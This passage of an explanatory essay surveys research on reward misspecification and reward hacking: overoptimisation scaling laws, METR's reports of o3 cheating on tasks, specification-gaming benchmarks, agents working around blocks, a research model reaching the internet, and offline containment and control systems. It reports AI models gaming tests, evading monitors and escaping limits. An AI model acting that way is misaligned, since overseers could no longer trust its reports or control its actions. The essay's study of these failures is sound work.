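The proof starts from the possible state with the highest reward among those whose real value is at or above the chosen level. From there, the system can slightly reduce an omitted quantity and use the freed resource to increase a rewarded one. This raises the reward, so the state with the highest reward overall must have a real value below the chosen level. The final loss is modest in the website example because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0.

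The theorem describes the end point of optimisation, and a more capable planner should get closer to it. The theorem doesn't apply if the planner leaves the omitted quantities unchanged, because every gain in reward is then a real gain. A filter could keep those quantities unchanged, but its designers would have to know which quantities the reward omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss by regularly revising the reward to include whatever currently matters most. This works if the planner changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision and doesn't waste resources. The result is therefore a stronger argument against leaving a reward fixed than against using an incomplete one.

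Rewarding something extra can do as much damage as leaving something out. Suppose the soup robot earns 100 points for each delivery and can make one delivery an hour. If its designers add 5 points for every minute it spends on its charger, it can earn 300 points an hour by staying there and never delivering soup. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight reward for a means to the goal can have this effect in a simple environment where the planner can collect the small reward constantly but the large one only rarely.

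### Larger networks and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a flawed reward does more harm when the model is more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic and a diabetes patient's blood sugar, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks on these rewards, with network sizes that differed by factors of 100 to 10,000.

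In one traffic simulation, the real gowas a short average journey, but the reward was for a high average speed. Small networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. However, people stuck behind the stopped car had much longer journeys.

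With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the real goal. In four of these cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Other increases in capability also hurt performance on the real goal, including finer control of a car's acceleration in a traffic simulation and, eventually, more training in Riverraid.

Some of these failures are debatable because they depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the real goal. The larger blood-sugar networks reduced the patient's medical risk but counted as worse because they used more insulin, which cost the patient more. The larger epidemic networks kept hospital use and restrictions low on average but scored worse because early restrictions might be politically unpopular.

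The other four flawed rewards did not cause a drop as networks grew. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game. A proxy can remain useful under strong optimisation if the best way to satisfy it also serves the real goal.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector performed near or below chance on at least one of five tests.

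### How far can a model optimise a reward model?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and tracked the large one's scores, which represented real quality.

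One way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one that the small reward model rates highest. Another is reinforcement learning. The team measured how far each method moved the model from its original behaviour by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When choosing the best of n answers,

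d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The real score R then followed these curves:

Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model begin to dominate. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, values chosen only for illustration. The first curve gives these scores:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Real score R |
|---|---|---|
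| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10, even though the small reward model gives the chosen answer a higher score. Gao and colleagues found the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

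The decline was gentler with larger reward models, as Karwowski and colleagues noted, which appears in the formulas as a lower β. But a larger planner did not exploit a reward model more. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with about the same gap between predicted and real scores. This is evidence against a simple rule that bigger planners exploit fixed rewards more, though the team compared only two sizes. The team also thought these models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

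The formulas also suggest that if developers collect new judgements and retrain the reward model k times during reinforcement learning, the final score rises by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same after each update and that the distances add up.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. When the researchers corrected for length, the decline from too much optimisation persisted and may have become worse. As Yudkowsky's argument predicts, blocking one easy way to raise the score did not remove the underlying problem.

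### Cheating on tests

The planners in these experiments probably had no representation of what their designers wanted. Recent language models can often describe the intended solution but still get a high score another way. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a model meets the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, and *reward hacking* when the target is a reward or test score.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a range of programming and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. On another set, RE-Bench, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30%, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see how it would be scored, or because the tasks were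 harder.

In one case, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan it had just proposed followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" each time. METR knew of only one instance of comparable cheating by the people who attempted its tasks, even though they earned more for higher scores. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight tests, five of which do not involve coding. In one, a model that records sales can reach its quota only by entering invalid ones. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and can either report the problem or make up a summary. Every leading model tested gamed most of the eight tests at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often,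 and two Claude models least often.

The team also compared four pairs of models, each with an earlier version and one given further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability alone, since the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress on a task to have a chance to cheat.

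Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort cheated more at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one test in which more reasoning reduced cheating. The Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort, so a little reasoning seems to have reduced their cheating.

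### Do newer models cheat more?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has long warned that advanced AI would be dangerous. Its review of the evidence, Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, nevertheless calls the results mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. The review cites findings in both directions:

- Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, found that more capable models generally did cheat more, but not among OpenAI's GPT models.
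- ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, but not among Claude models.
- SpecBench, a test of long programming projects, found less cheating by more capable models.
- On METR's programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way.

A more capable model could cheat more or less often than a weaker one, because it needs to cheat on fewer tasks but may be better at finding ways to do it. Suppose a weaker model can't solve 60% of a set of tasks honestly and finds a way to cheat on a tenth of those, so it cheats on 6% of all the tasks. A stronger model fails to solve only 10% honestly but finds a way to cheat on half of those, so it cheats on 5%. If both models get harder tasks, fail to solve 80% of them honestly, and find ways to cheat on the same fractions of those as before, the weaker one cheats on 8% of all the tasks and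 the stronger one on 40%.

Some evidence fits this explanation. According to Rogero, Kunvar Thaman used a benchmark to find that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions, and METR found something similar in 2026. If so, a developer could report less cheating on an old benchmark even though its newer model would cheat more on the difficult work people want it to do.

The task can matter more than the model's family. The two Claude models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests had the lowest rates, but METR reported that a later Claude model, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of task attempts in an early version of its MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had found an existing solution instead of working one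 out. These figures use different definitions, so they can't show a trend between generations.

Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to cheat. If the chance of cheating is 0.7% per task, as it was for o3 on METR's easier set, a model that works through 100 independent tasks has about a 50% chance of cheating at least once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that a long-running model's persistence gives it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, one such model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

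The evidence is clearer that cheating becomes more sophisticated. Early examples of reward hacking were typically harmless, such as a boat-racing program that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. METR considered most of o3's cheating easy to detect because the model openly described what it was doing. By 2026, some attempts involved many more steps, and the attack on Hugging Face in July did damage outside the test. So a model that cheats less often could still do more harm.

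### Instructions, penalties and judges

Many of the constraints in these tests were only instructions, which a model can ignore. METR added different sentences to the prompt for one research task, ran o3 on each version 20 times, and recorded how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
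| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

Each difference of 5 points represents a single run, so these results don't show that any of the instructions worked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did substantially reduce gaming by telling models not to exploit a particular feature of a test, and also by giving them a way to say that they couldn't complete the task. Neither eliminated it. A specific prohibition may work better than a general one because the model has less to interpret, but whoever writes it must already know which exploit to forbid.

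Byrnes expects that punishing a model for detected lies will favour careful lies, and METR cites experiments at OpenAI in which training against cheating sometimes led models to cheat in ways the monitor missed. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that it has become harder to catch. When a monitor finds a flaw in the scoring program, METR suggests fixing the flaw instead of punishing the model.

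Judges have a similar weakness, since a planner can learn what a judge rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested what o3 did when a user's instructions conflicted with what it believed the grader wanted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training continued.

Another method, *inoculation prompting*, changes what a model learns from cheating. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. It then told models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that cheating no longer meant disobeying. This was more successful at preventing the other bad behaviour. The method is not meant to stop the cheating itself, and later work found that its protection is incomplete.

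### Removing the means to act

Running a model on a computer that has no connection to the answer keeps it from looking the answer up, even if it would break a rule against doing so. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating, although preventing every kind is usually impractical.

Partial blocks can fail in the way Yudkowsky describes. When the team behind the Chinese model Qwen blocked some of the actions its programming agents could use to find answers online, the agents tried to get around the block. Each block removed one way to find answers but left others. Disconnecting a machine from the internet removes a whole class of actions without anyone having to list them.

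OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that the access lasted two and a half hours. OpenAI has since moved frontier training and evaluation to offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

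OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also halts output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which may be much longer and may depend on people or learned monitors.

An offline environment, like a shield, limits a model no matter how capable it is, as long as every route to the outside is closed and the model can't reopen one. These measures are too recent for anyone to know how well they will work on more capable models.

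Fixed constraints also block only the actions that depend on what they remove. A model with no internet access can still cheat on a test inside its own environment, or write a misleading report for the people who read its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* therefore proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would make a complete, evidence-based argument about the risks, as other safety-critical industries do. OpenAI concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.
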